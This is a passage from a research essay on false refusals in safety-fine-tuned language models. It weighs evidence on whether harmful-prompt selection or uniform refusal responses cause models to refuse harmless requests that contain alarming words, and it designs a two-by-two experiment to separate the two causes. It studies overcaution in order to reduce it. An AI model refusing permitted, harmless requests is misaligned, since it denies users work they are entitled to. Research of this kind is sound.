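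The length of training may also matter. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that when a sufficiently capable model is trained for a long time on worked reasoning, its performance on new kinds of problems first falls and then recovers. An experiment that ends training before the recovery can therefore make SFT look worse than it is.

### Why prompts can't be the whole cause

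Kim and Kim greatly reduced false refusals by changing the responses while keeping the harmful prompts fixed, so the prompts do not fully determine the shortcut. Someone who thinks the prompts cause it could reply that this training data contained few harmless prompts with alarming words, and that with enough such prompts the form of the refusals would stop mattering. No experiment has tested this reply.

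Responses to the harmless prompts matter too. López-Ávila and colleagues kept nearly all of a set of 5,000 harmless prompts but replaced the responses, which came from an outside dataset, with ones that Qwen3-8B wrote itself. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Unlike the old responses, the new ones had also passed an automatic check for refusals, so the researchers don't attribute the whole improvement to the change of source. But the refusals of harmful prompts were the same in both cases, so changing responses can help even without making the refusals more varied.

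Anthropic found that rewriting the responses in its advice dataset mattered far more than rewriting the prompts. This suggests the same conclusion, although the finding concerns misconduct rather than false refusals.

*From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of prompt and response diversity on general instructions. It used sets of 10,000 examples selected from a pool of 117,000, with all the responses written by one model. Going from the least to the most varied vocabulary in the responses raised the trained model's score by about 5 points, where 50 means equal to a model trained on a random selection. Varied vocabulary in the prompts lowered the score by about the same amount, while covering more kinds of task in the prompts raised it by about 5. Varied responses still helped when response length was held near 500 tokens. But selecting examples by their responses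 also changes which prompts they contain, so this study doesn't separate the effects of prompts and responses either.

### The missing two-by-two experiment

Separating the two causes requires an experiment that varies both. All four conditions would use the same harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones. In the narrow conditions, alarming words would appear only in harmful prompts. In the broad conditions, half the harmless prompts would contain those words too, in the same style and at the same length.

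| | Uniform targets | Varied targets |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow prompts | One general refusal with a general reason | A refusal with a reason specific to each request |
| Broad prompts | The same general refusal and reason | The same specific refusals and reasons |

One model would write all the targets, with equal average length and the refusal statement in the same place, and would also answer all the harmless prompts. A fifth and sixth condition could shuffle the specific reasons among the harmful prompts, to check whether they have to match the request. The outcomes would mean different things:

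| Effect on false refusals | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only broad prompts reduce them | The prompts cause the shortcut, and developers can keep stock refusals |
| Only varied targets reduce them | Uniform targets cause it, and harmless lookalikes are not enough to correct it |
| Each reduces them, and the gains add up | Prompts and targets contribute separately |
| Either one removes most of them | The shortcut needs both narrow prompts and uniform targets, so developers can fix whichever is cheaper |
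| Only the combination works | Each change leaves another shortcut available, such as a table that links each keyword to a reason |

Existing results make the first two outcomes less likely, because separate studies have reduced false refusals by changing only the prompts or only the targets. The other three are harder to tell apart, because they differ in whether varied targets help as much with broad prompts as with narrow ones. With one run per condition and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.12 between those two benefits. Using the 1,319 hard prompts in OR-Bench would reduce that to about 0.05, and repeating the training runs would show how much the results vary from one trained model to another.
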